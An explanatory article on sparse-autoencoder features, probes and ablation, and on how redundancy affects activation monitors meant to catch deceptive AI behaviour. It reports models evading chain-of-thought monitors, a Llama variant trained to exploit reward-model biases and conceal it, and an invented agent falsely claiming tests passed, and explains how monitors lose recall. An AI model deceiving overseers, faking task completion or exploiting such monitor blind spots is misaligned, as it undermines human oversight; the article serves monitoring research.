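# Redundant feature signals: what survives when individual features are removed, and what this means for monitoring model internals

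## Features, probes and what it means to remove a feature

A language model processes text by computing long vectors of numbers, which can hold information that never appears in its output. Developers train small classifiers to detect some of that information, such as whether the model is deceiving a user or helping with an attack. Several parts of a vector often carry the same information, so a classifier may still detect it after an engineer removes one part. Researchers call such a signal redundant. Redundancy helps a safety monitor only if the monitor reads the remaining copies, and sometimes a single cause removes them all.

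Developers have a new reason in 2026 to want monitors of model internals. The easiest way to check a reasoning model has been to read its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this check has weakened because Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade them. The next version, released in November, is even better at such evasion in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

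### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector for each token, called the activation, which usually has thousands of entries.

A direction is a unit vector *u* in the same space. Multiplying an activation *h* by *u* entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection *h·u*, which measures how far *h* points along *u*. If deceptive passages tend to have a larger projection on some direction than honest passages do, that projection works as a crude detector of deception.

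The individual entries of an activation rarely match a concept that a person would recognise. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths,

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where training sets the matrix W_enc and the vector b_enc, and the function φ turns most entries of the result into zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation, approximately, from the strengths that remain:

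h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

A feature is one unit of this dictionary. It has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ that changes from token to token.

The dictionaries are large. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with roughly half a million features, keeping only the 64 strongest on each token during training. An activation has far fewer entries than the dictionary has features, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and many overlap. Keeping only 64 features also loses some information, as Tillman and Mossing point out, so a concept can be missing from the active features and still be present in the activation.

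A person, or more often another language model, labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest and writing a short description. The label is a guess about what the feature tracks, so "deception feature" is shorthand for "feature that was strong on the deceptive texts the labeler read".

### Probes and monitors

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from activations or features. It multiplies each feature's strength by a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

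p = sigmoid(w·z + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The standard baseline, logistic regression on the activations of one layer, uses the same formula without an SAE, with the activation *h* in place of *z*.

Studies disagree on whether probes predict better from SAE features or from raw activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built probes that predict, before an AI agent acts, whether it needs an external tool and how risky its next tool call will be. They found that raw activations gave better predictions, but kept SAE features because an auditor can look up which features set off a warning. Tillman and Mossing found that SAE features gave better predictions on content moderation and similar tasks, using probes that read each feature's highest activation in a passage.

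Such a probe uses only a small part of the dictionary. Tillman and Mossing averaged each feature's strength over the positive examples and over the negative ones, ranked the features by the difference between the two averages, and found that keeping about the top 1,000 worked well. A backup signal in the hundreds of thousands of other features has no effect on the finished probe.

A monitor is a probe in use. It scores live activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Take an invented coding agent that sometimes writes "All tests passed" without having run any tests. The monitor scores the token "passed" from three features, with b = −4 and an alarm threshold of 0.8:

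| Feature (invented label) | Weight | Strength in a false report | Strength in an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Concealment | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reassuring tone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the false report the weighted sum is 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6. Adding *b* gives 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88, so the alarm goes off. The honest report gets 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, which comes out at 0.03. (Real monitors usually pool many tokens first. Tatsat and Shater average the activations of the last 32 before the action.)

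OpenAI runs monitors of this general type in production. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions activation classifiers added to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first of four layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes those probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms, since a more expensive reviewer looks at whatever they flag. Traffic from OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to that reviewer.

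### Three operations with one name

Papers use "removing a feature" for three procedures that change different things. Confusing them is easy, and it leads to wrong conclusions about safety.

The procedure that needs the least compute deletes inputs to a fixed probe. An engineer sets one or more entries of *z* to zero, leaves *w* and *b* unchanged, and scores the same examples again. Tatsat and Shater do this with the highest-ranked features of their probes. In the invented monitor, deleting the reassuring tone feature lowers the false report's score from 0.88 to 0.82, which still triggers the alarm, while deleting the false completion feature lowers it to 0.12, which does not. The test doesn't require running the language model, so the engineer can use previously recorded activations. It shows whether this particular monitor still works. Tatsat and Shater present their ablations as evidence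 about the monitor, and say that finding out what causes the agent's tool calls would require interventions while the model is generating text.

Refitting goes further. The engineer removes a direction *u* from every activation in a dataset,

h′ = h − (h·u)u,

which leaves each altered activation with a projection of exactly zero on *u*. Then the engineer trains a new probe on the altered activations and tests it on examples it has not seen. If it predicts the concept, the information is still there. If it fails, the conclusion is narrower, because a linear probe can miss something that a more flexible classifier would pick up. This is why concept erasure, the attempt to change activations so that no probe can beat chance, always has to state which kind of probe it means.

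Subtracting an SAE feature's contribution zᵢdᵢ is a weaker edit than removing its direction dᵢ, because other active features may overlap with dᵢ and leave some projection onto it. The phrase "removed the feature" can therefore refer to different edits in different papers.

The remaining procedure removes part of the model while it runs. The part can be an SAE feature, a direction, a neuron or an attention head, which is a component that moves information between token positions. The engineer changes an activation, runs the later layers on the altered vector, and checks the model's output. This tests whether the model needs the part for a given behaviour. An unchanged output is weaker evidence against the part's role than it may seem, because later components sometimes partly offset the loss, an effect researchers call compensation or self-repair.

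Suppose the engineer runs all three procedures on the coding agent's false-completion feature. After the engineer deletes the feature from the fixed probe, the probe no longer flags any false reports. The engineer then removes the feature's direction from the activations and trains a new probe, which puts more weight on concealment and separates false reports from honest ones as well as the old probe did. Finally, the engineer removes the direction from the running agent and gives it a hundred tasks with broken tests. The agent writes "All tests passed" as often as before.

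So the monitor no longer works, the information is still there, and the model works without the feature. All three results are correct, but each would mislead someone who saw only that one. An engineer who ran only the test on the live agent might call the feature unimportant and drop it from the monitor, which would then miss every false report. An engineer who only retrained the probe might conclude that nothing was lost. That is true for a team with labelled examples and time to train a new probe, but the monitor already in service will keep failing until it is retrained.

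The reverse can also happen if the later layers depend only on the false-completion direction while the monitor puts most of its weight on concealment. Removing the false-completion direction then stops the live agent's false reports but barely changes the monitor's scores on recorded false reports.

### What fills the gap, and how to score the result

Ablation is the general term for removing a feature, direction or component. Methods differ in what value they put in its place. Zero ablation uses zero, which is a natural choice for SAE features because most are already zero on most tokens. It can be a poor choice for an attention head, whose output may never be near zero in normal operation. The model may then perform worse because later layers receive unusual input, regardless of what the head contributed to the concept. Mean ablation uses the average over a dataset, which keeps the usual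 level but removes the variation. Resample ablation uses the value from another input, which is realistic but brings in information from that other text.

Two common measures of a probe's success are AUROC and recall at a fixed threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, and 0.5 is chance. Recall at a fixed threshold is the share of positive cases that the probe flags after the ablation, with the threshold left unchanged.

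The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose we ablate the false-completion feature in the fixed probe, using a test set with equal numbers of false and honest reports, all with the strengths given earlier. The feature's average over this set is 1.0, while a value drawn from another report is equally likely to be 2.0 or 0.

| False-completion feature | Score, false report | Score, honest report | AUROC | Recall at 0.8 |
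|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.88 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mean ablation | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Resample ablation | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.62 or 0.03 | 0.75 | 50% |

After zero ablation, AUROC remains perfect because concealment still gives every false report a higher score than every honest one. But the monitor flags none of the false reports, because every score is now below the alarm threshold. Reporting only AUROC would make the monitor look undamaged.

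Zero and mean ablation give the same AUROC for any linear probe with a fixed *w* and *b*. Each sets the feature to one constant value in every example, so only the other features determine the order of the scores. Going from zero to the mean adds the same amount to every weighted sum (here 2.0 × 1.0 = 2) without changing their order. The scores do change, so recall at a fixed threshold can depend on which constant the experimenter picked. Resample ablation puts in a different value each time, which also changes the order. In this example, it makes AUROC look worse and recall look better. Results from papers that use different ablation methods are therefore hard to compare directly.

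Recall at the existing threshold describes a deployed monitor's performance more accurately than AUROC does, provided the false alarm rate is reported with it. AUROC shows how much a developer could recover by moving the threshold. Recall is harder to measure on live traffic than on a test set, because nobody has labelled the cases that the monitor let through. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity its probes don't flag and sends it to the next layer for review, which gives the company at least a sample of what the probes miss.

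## How one concept comes to be spread over many features

The monitor for the invented coding agent catches false reports with two features, false completion and concealment. Whether it can spare one of them depends on how the two divide the information. To see the extremes, let each of two features, X and Y, be either on (1) or off (0), and let T be 1 when the concept is present. Suppose first that both features copy T. They never differ, so only two rows occur:

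| X | Y | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that T is the exclusive-or of the two features, which means that the concept is present when exactly one of them is on:

| X | Y | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both signals are distributed, but only the copied one is redundant. Without Y, X still gives the copied concept exactly. Under exclusive-or, if all four combinations of X and Y are equally common, X alone gives no information about the concept, because the concept is present half the time whether X is on or off.

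In information theory, the mutual information I(X;T) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two features jointly give about T into parts, which *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) defines. Redundant information is available from either feature alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) uses the two tables above as its opening examples. The copied bit gives one bit of redundant information, exclusive-or gives one bit of synergistic information, and the other parts are zero in each case.

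Write R for the redundant part, U for the unique parts and S for the synergistic part:

I(X;T) = R + U_X

I(Y;T) = R + U_Y

I(X,Y;T) = R + U_X + U_Y + S

An experimenter can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right has four unknowns. Subtracting ordinary mutual information terms therefore can't separate the parts, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains, so researchers have to define one part independently before they can compute the rest. Two equally informative features aren't necessarily redundant. In an example from *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), two features each give one bit about the target, but the bits are different, so losing either feature loses half the information.

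In these equations, deleting Y leaves I(X;T), so the information lost is U_Y + S. If the loss is zero, all of Y's information about T was redundant with X. If the loss is positive, the ablation doesn't show whether Y carried information of its own or was useful only in combination with X.

A linear probe can't detect exclusive-or, and its AUROC on the table is 0.5 whatever its weights. It can use other kinds of synergy, though. Suppose a false report and a cheerful tone each add 1 to the strength of the false-completion feature, while a tone feature tracks only the tone. Subtracting the tone feature from the false-completion feature identifies every false report. The tone feature has no information about false reports by itself, but deleting it makes the monitor worse because a false-completion strength of 1 could then come from either source.

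### Several cues for one concept

A concept can be spread over many features partly because it covers several behaviors. A model that hides something may praise the question, change the subject or answer in generalities, and a different feature may respond to each behavior.

An independent researcher found something like this in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic and its collaborators had released for auditing research. The model had learned in training to exploit biases in a reward model and to conceal that aim. The researcher used 3,573 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response concealing the aim and the other confessing it. The researcher averaged the layer-50 activations over each response, passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features, and compared each feature's strength between the two kinds of response. After correction for the number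 of tests, 43 features were stronger on the concealing responses.

One feature activated most strongly on stock self-descriptions such as "As an AI language model", and another on responses that began by praising the question. When the researcher ran the same texts through the original Llama, without the deceptive training, the gap between concealment and confession shrank from 0.0122 to 0.0015 for the self-description feature, but only from 0.0398 to 0.0200 for the praise feature. So part of the signal comes from wording that also affects these features in an ordinary model.

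The study didn't remove any features, so it can't show whether a monitor would still work without the praise feature. The 43 features might measure many separate cues or measure the same few cues many times. The count is also slightly uncertain, because one of the five features listed as passing the corrected threshold has a p-value about six times that threshold. The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone.

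Cues like these are redundant only where they occur together. If half of the concealing responses open with praise and the other half with a stock self-description, the feature for each cue covers cases that the other misses. If every concealing response contains both cues, the second feature adds little accuracy to the first, so either can be removed.

### Copies at other layers and tokens

A model can also hold the same information in several places. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention heads copy this information to later tokens.

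Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, encountered this copying while studying how Google's small Gemma 2 2B model names the first letter of a word. Up to layer 17, ablating features at the word's own token could change the answer. After that layer, ablating them had little effect because attention had already copied the letter to the prompt's final token, from which the model predicts its answer.

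Copies like these share an origin, so the timing of a removal matters. Removing the letter at the word's token in an early layer should also prevent the later copy. Removing it there in layer 20 leaves the final token's copy alone. A monitor that reads stored activations from both positions has a spare if an engineer deletes one of its inputs, but it may have none if something suppresses the information before the model copies it. (This differs from compensation, because the copy exists before any removal.)

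### What the dictionary adds

The SAE brings a further source of spread. Training an SAE means minimising a loss of roughly this form:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (penalty on active features)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and λ sets the penalty for using more features or stronger ones. Some designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active features instead. Neither objective requires one feature per concept.

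The mildest consequence is feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found two features for tokens that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. They detected such splits by training a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and measuring its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall. When a feature had split, adding the missing part to the probe typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Neither of the two L features can replace the other, so deleting the uppercase one removes the signal for uppercase tokens.

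Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE, with about 16,000 features on layer 3, had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with a probe for that letter was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the main feature's on other S words, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and the effect vanished when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from that feature.

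The penalty explains why this happens. Every token "short" also starts with S, so representing both facts separately takes two active features. If these contribute unit vectors at right angles to each other, their strengths add up to 2. A single feature pointing along the sum rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty by merging the two and turning the general feature off on that token. Chanin and colleagues proved that this lowers the loss whenever a specific feature implies a general one, and they reproduced the effect in a toy dataset of four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped firing where the specific one was present.

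"A is for Absorption" measures absorption in real SAEs by finding words that a probe on the raw activations classified correctly while the obvious letter features did not activate. A case counted only if ablating one other feature had a far larger effect than ablating any of the rest, and if that feature's direction aligned at least slightly with the probe's. This method probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases where several features absorb the letter together. Absorption still appeared in all of the several hundred SAEs tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. None of the SAEs had single letter features that classified words as well as the probe did.

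Absorption can look like redundancy in an ablation test. On the word "short", deleting the "starts with S" feature has no effect because it was already at zero, and the letter can still be read from another feature. But that other feature can't back up the general one on "sample" or "seven", because it doesn't activate on those words. A monitor that uses a general deception feature could similarly miss one particular kind of lie, and examining the texts that activate the feature most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap.

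A narrow dictionary has the opposite problem. When an SAE has too few features to give each concept its own, it mixes parts of the missing concepts into the features it has. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. Its simplest example has two concepts and an SAE with a single feature. The first concept occurs a quarter of the time, and the second occurs only alongside it, in a fifth of those cases. The feature should track only the more common concept, but it also picked up a component of the rarer one, about a quarter as large, because reconstructing both slightly wrong gives a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the feature picked up a negative component of the rarer one.

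Suppose a small SAE has no feature for concealment, and that concealing passages tend to be apologetic, vague and long. Feature hedging would mix a little concealment into the SAE's features for apology, vagueness and length. A probe could then detect concealment by combining those three features, which would make the concept look widely spread in the model even though the model may represent it along a single direction.

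Hedging occurs in SAEs trained on real language models as well as in toy models. The researchers added 64 features to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, continued training, and measured how far the old features moved along the new directions, compared with random directions. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even at 65,536. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so no width eliminates both.

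### Dictionary size and random seed

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that making a dictionary larger does not make it settle on the model's true units, so the number of features involving a concept is not a reliable count of its copies. In their example, a small dictionary has three colour features and three shape features, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. Blue is then spread over three features, but none is a spare copy of another, because deleting the blue-square feature loses blue squares and leaves blue circles and triangles unaffected.

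One experiment tested this idea by moving features between SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 Small. Some features from the larger SAE improved the smaller one's reconstruction because they added information it lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. Other features made reconstruction worse when added, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Those features helped only when they replaced their counterparts.

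A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE instead of on activations. One meta-SAE with 2,304 features was trained on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE, and it used about four of its features to describe each direction. Its description of an "Einstein" feature included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. Many features therefore have readable parts, but nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, and the experiment doesn't establish that the parts are more fundamental than the features.

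The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. A safety team that finds seven deception features in one SAE could find four or twelve in another SAE trained on the same model.

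This is less of a problem if the unshared features have little effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features which recur across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Even the unstable features tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions across seeds. Two SAEs can divide the same region of activation space along different lines, just as the same plane can be described with different pairs of axes.

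A stricter test is whether removing a feature from one SAE has the same effect as removing its partner from another. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched them one to one with features in each of the other four by how close their directions were, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then ablated each member of a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

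A feature in one SAE might correspond to several in another, so Li also tried two replacements that could combine features. One combined up to eight features of the second SAE, chosen one at a time. The other used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features while discouraging large weights.

| Setting | One-to-one match | Up to 8 features | Ridge combination |
|---|---|---|---|
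| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 (12%) | 345 (13%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 (41%) | 1,104 (43%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 (70%) | 1,852 (72%) |

The matches are not just chance, since no pair passed when Li swapped partners at random. But the extra features hardly helped. Among the pairs with weakly matching directions, at most 11 passed in any setting, out of between 544 and 2,048, even with the ridge combination. If most failures came from simple splitting, using eight features should have made many of those pairs pass.

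One reason is that a feature consists of more than its direction. Li measures the mismatch between two features at the layer where the ablation happens as

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, *ρ* measures how closely their strengths agree from token to token, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Take two features with identical directions and equal overall strength, so that *c* and *r* are both 1. Their mismatch is 2 − 2ρ, and it stays within the limit of 0.25 only if *ρ* is at least 0.875. Two SAEs can therefore cover the same region of activation space, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, and still contain features that are active at different times. This simple measure correctly predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting.

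Li's percentages depend on a chosen tolerance and come from image models, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for language models. They are still a good reason to repeat an ablation with a second seed before treating its result as a fact about the model.

### What a sparse code can leave out

In the cases so far, the dictionary has made a concept look more spread out than it is, but it can also make a concept look less spread out. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that a sparse code tends to keep a stable verbal cue and drop the rest of the behaviour, which is more varied.

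Their model divides an activation into a cue along one direction, such as the word "wait" in a chain of thought, and a remainder spread evenly at random over many others. It assumes the best case for the dictionary, which is that it contains exactly the right directions, all at right angles. Under a penalty λ on the total strength, the best code then shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. If λ/2 is 0.3 and the cue and the remainder each have a size of about 1, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7. If the remainder covers four directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.5, and the code keeps about 35% of the remainder's squared size. If it covers a hundred directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.1, and the code keeps only 0.04%, even though the activation still contains the whole remainder.

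Their experiments are consistent with this mechanism but don't test it directly. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In one Gemma 3 12B layer, only 23 of the 100 features showed a large response, and 55 showed no clear response.

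Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words, using Gemini 3 Pro to write counterexamples, and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Their standard was severe, because a feature had to stay inactive on lookalike text and active under any rewording that kept the reasoning. A useful but imperfect detector would fail, and a feature with gaps caused by absorption probably would too. They accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, which a search for single features can't rule out.

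Several features can be active on the same few words, so they could all stop activating when the model phrases things differently. A probe trained on them would therefore have less redundancy than the number of features suggests. The concealment features that respond to praise and stock self-descriptions raise this concern.

### Telling the two apart

When deleting a feature changes little, the model may hold another copy of the signal, or the dictionary may have split one signal into pieces. Average recall can hide the difference. If a dictionary splits a concept evenly into twenty features that are never active together, deleting one lowers average recall only from 100% to about 95%, even though the monitor now misses every example where that feature was active. Measuring recall on only those examples distinguishes the two cases, because it falls to zero if the signal was split but holds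 up if the signal was redundant.

Features that are active together need a different check, because they may both measure the same direction. The engineer can remove the first feature's direction from the activation and run the SAE's encoder again. If the second feature becomes inactive, the two probably depended on the same projection, and the monitor had only one source of information. If the second feature stays strongly active and still separates positive from negative cases, the activation holds the concept in more than one direction.

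The dictionary can also represent two of the model's features as one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Suppose the model writes a concept of strength *t* along two directions, *a* and *b*. The activation then contains *ta* + *tb* = *t*(*a* + *b*), so a single feature along *a* + *b* rebuilds it perfectly. Exact copies, the clearest case of redundancy, can therefore show up as one feature. Deleting that feature removes both copies and makes the signal look fragile. To find the second copy, the engineer needs inputs where one copy occurs without the other, or an edit that removes *a* and leaves *b* in place.

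It also helps to examine the space the features span instead of counting them. For the 43 concealment features, a researcher could check how many clearly different directions they contain, test whether a second SAE trained with another seed finds the same region, and delete features together when they are active on the same responses. If 20 of the 43 turned out to respond to praise for the question, a monitor built on those 20 would rely on a single cue, and all 20 would stop activating if the model stopped praising questions.

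## What a fixed probe loses when features are removed

A fixed linear probe can't change its weights when a feature is removed, so zeroing feature *i* subtracts exactly wᵢzᵢ, the feature's weight times its value, from the probe's weighted sum, however many similar features the probe reads. Redundancy helps only if the remaining sum still separates positive cases from negative ones and crosses the alarm threshold on the positive ones.

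### How much each feature adds

Suppose a probe gives the same weight to *n* features, each of which averages *d* higher in positive cases than in negative ones. Within each group, each feature also varies for unrelated reasons, such as topic or writing style, and this noise has variance 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the noise in any two features.

The averages add up, so the two groups' totals are *nd* apart. The noise adds up too. Each feature contributes its own variance of 1 and each pair contributes 2*r*, which makes the total variance n + n(n − 1)r. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives the squared separation:

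D² = (nd)² / (n + n(n − 1)r) = nd² / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the totals in each group follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random cases, each with its own noise.

With twenty features and d = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Features left | AUROC, independent noise (r = 0) | AUROC, correlated noise (r = 0.2) |
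|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.943 | 0.765 |
| 19 | 0.938 | 0.764 |
| 15 | 0.915 | 0.759 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.748 |
| 5 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

Losing one feature hardly matters in either column. Losing ten costs 0.075 when the noise is independent and only 0.017 when it is correlated.

Removing some of the correlated features does little harm because each one adds little. Averaging cancels independent noise but not shared noise, so twenty features with r = 0.2 separate the groups only as well as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4.2, independent ones. Ten of them do as well as about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more features of the same kind would never bring the total above five. Even with only five left, the independent features separate the groups better than all twenty correlated ones, so surviving a removal is no evidence that a monitor is good.

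Every feature in this example is equally informative, so retraining the probe would produce equal weights again and the same AUROC as the fixed probe. Real features differ in how informative they are, so the old weights may no longer be the best ones for the features that remain.

### Recall can fall when the ranking survives

Suppose a monitor adds up twenty independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in honest reports and 0.5 in false ones. The totals for honest reports then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √20, about 4.47. An engineer sets the threshold so that 1% of honest reports trigger the alarm, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean, at 10.4. False reports average 10, just below the threshold, so the monitor catches 46% of them.

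Zeroing five features lowers the false reports' average score to 7.5, while the threshold stays at 10.4. AUROC falls only from 0.943 to 0.915, but recall halves to 23%. Lowering the threshold to 9.0 restores the 1% false alarm rate and raises recall to 35%. About half of the drop in recall therefore came from lost information, and the other half from the outdated threshold.

| | Independent noise | Correlated noise (r = 0.2) |
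|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all 20 features | 0.943 | 0.765 |
| AUROC, 15 features left | 0.915 | 0.759 |
| Recall, all 20 features | 46% | 9.6% |
| Recall, 15 left, old threshold | 23% | 2.1% |
| Recall, 15 left, threshold reset | 35% | 9.1% |

The correlated probe loses almost no information when features are removed, because redundancy preserves its ranking of cases. But its scores shift, so with a fixed threshold it misses more than three quarters of the cases it used to catch. Resetting the threshold recovers nearly all of them.

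The engineer may not need any labelled false reports to reset the threshold. If false reports are rare in live traffic, the engineer can set it at the score that 1% of recent traffic exceeds. But the engineer first has to notice that something is wrong, and the most visible symptom is a drop in false alarms, from 1% to 0.4% in the independent case, which is easy to mistake for an improvement.

The replacement value also affects recall. If the engineer fills the five gaps with averages from a test set in which half of the reports are false, each gap gets 0.25 instead of 0, and recall at the old threshold is 33%. On live traffic the average would be close to 0, so that test would overstate how well the monitor tolerates the removal.

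A threshold can also become outdated when the traffic changes, even if no feature is removed. Tatsat and Shater applied their tool-use probes to a second benchmark without retuning them and concluded that thresholds need recalibration when the set of tools changes.

### Tool-use probes in two language models

Tatsat and Shater also ran the ablation test on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their tool-need probe, which predicts whether the next step needs a tool, was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma.

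They zeroed the probe's highest-ranked features, left its weights unchanged, and rescored ten steps per model. They counted how many yes-or-no decisions flipped and measured the average absolute change in predicted probability.

| Model | Features zeroed | Share of the probe's features | Decisions flipped | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 2.5% | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
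| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 5% | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 2.5% | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 5% | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Tatsat and Shater interpret this to mean that the GPT-OSS probe relies on a small set of features, while Gemma spreads the signal over many.

Ten steps are too few for strong conclusions. If the two probes had the same true flip rate, a gap at least as wide as 4 against 1 would occur by chance about 30% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. For the gap of 4 against 0 in the rows where 5% of the features are removed, the figure is about 9%. The average changes in probability in those rows differ more clearly, at 0.431 against 0.058. There is no measure of spread for these averages, but a sevenfold gap suggests that the two probes behave differently.

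Flips are also an awkward measure because they depend on each step's starting probability. In one financial example, the GPT-OSS probe gave a request for a company's balance sheet a probability of 0.548 and a request for Tesla's income statement 0.881. A fall of 0.146 would flip the balance-sheet decision but not the Tesla one. If the ten Gemma steps started further from the 0.5 threshold than the ten GPT-OSS steps, Gemma would show fewer flips for the same change in probability.

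A flipped prediction can also be an improvement, since both probes are wrong on about a quarter of steps. Operators need to know which warnings disappear. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS skipped a needed tool 343 times, and the probe flagged about 258 of these omissions. An ablation that silenced those warnings would do far more harm than one that removed false alarms. Comparing recall and the false alarm rate before and after the ablation would distinguish the two cases. Both measures could be computed on all 1,993 held-out GPT-OSS steps and all 1,821 Gemma steps with little compute, because a fixed-probe test needs only the stored features.

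A more basic problem with the comparison is that the experiment changed the model, the number of features and the training penalty all at once. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a lasso penalty, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 features and an elastic net penalty.

### How the training penalty spreads or concentrates weight

With thousands of features and limited data, a probe can fit accidents of its training set. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

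lasso: loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

ridge: loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

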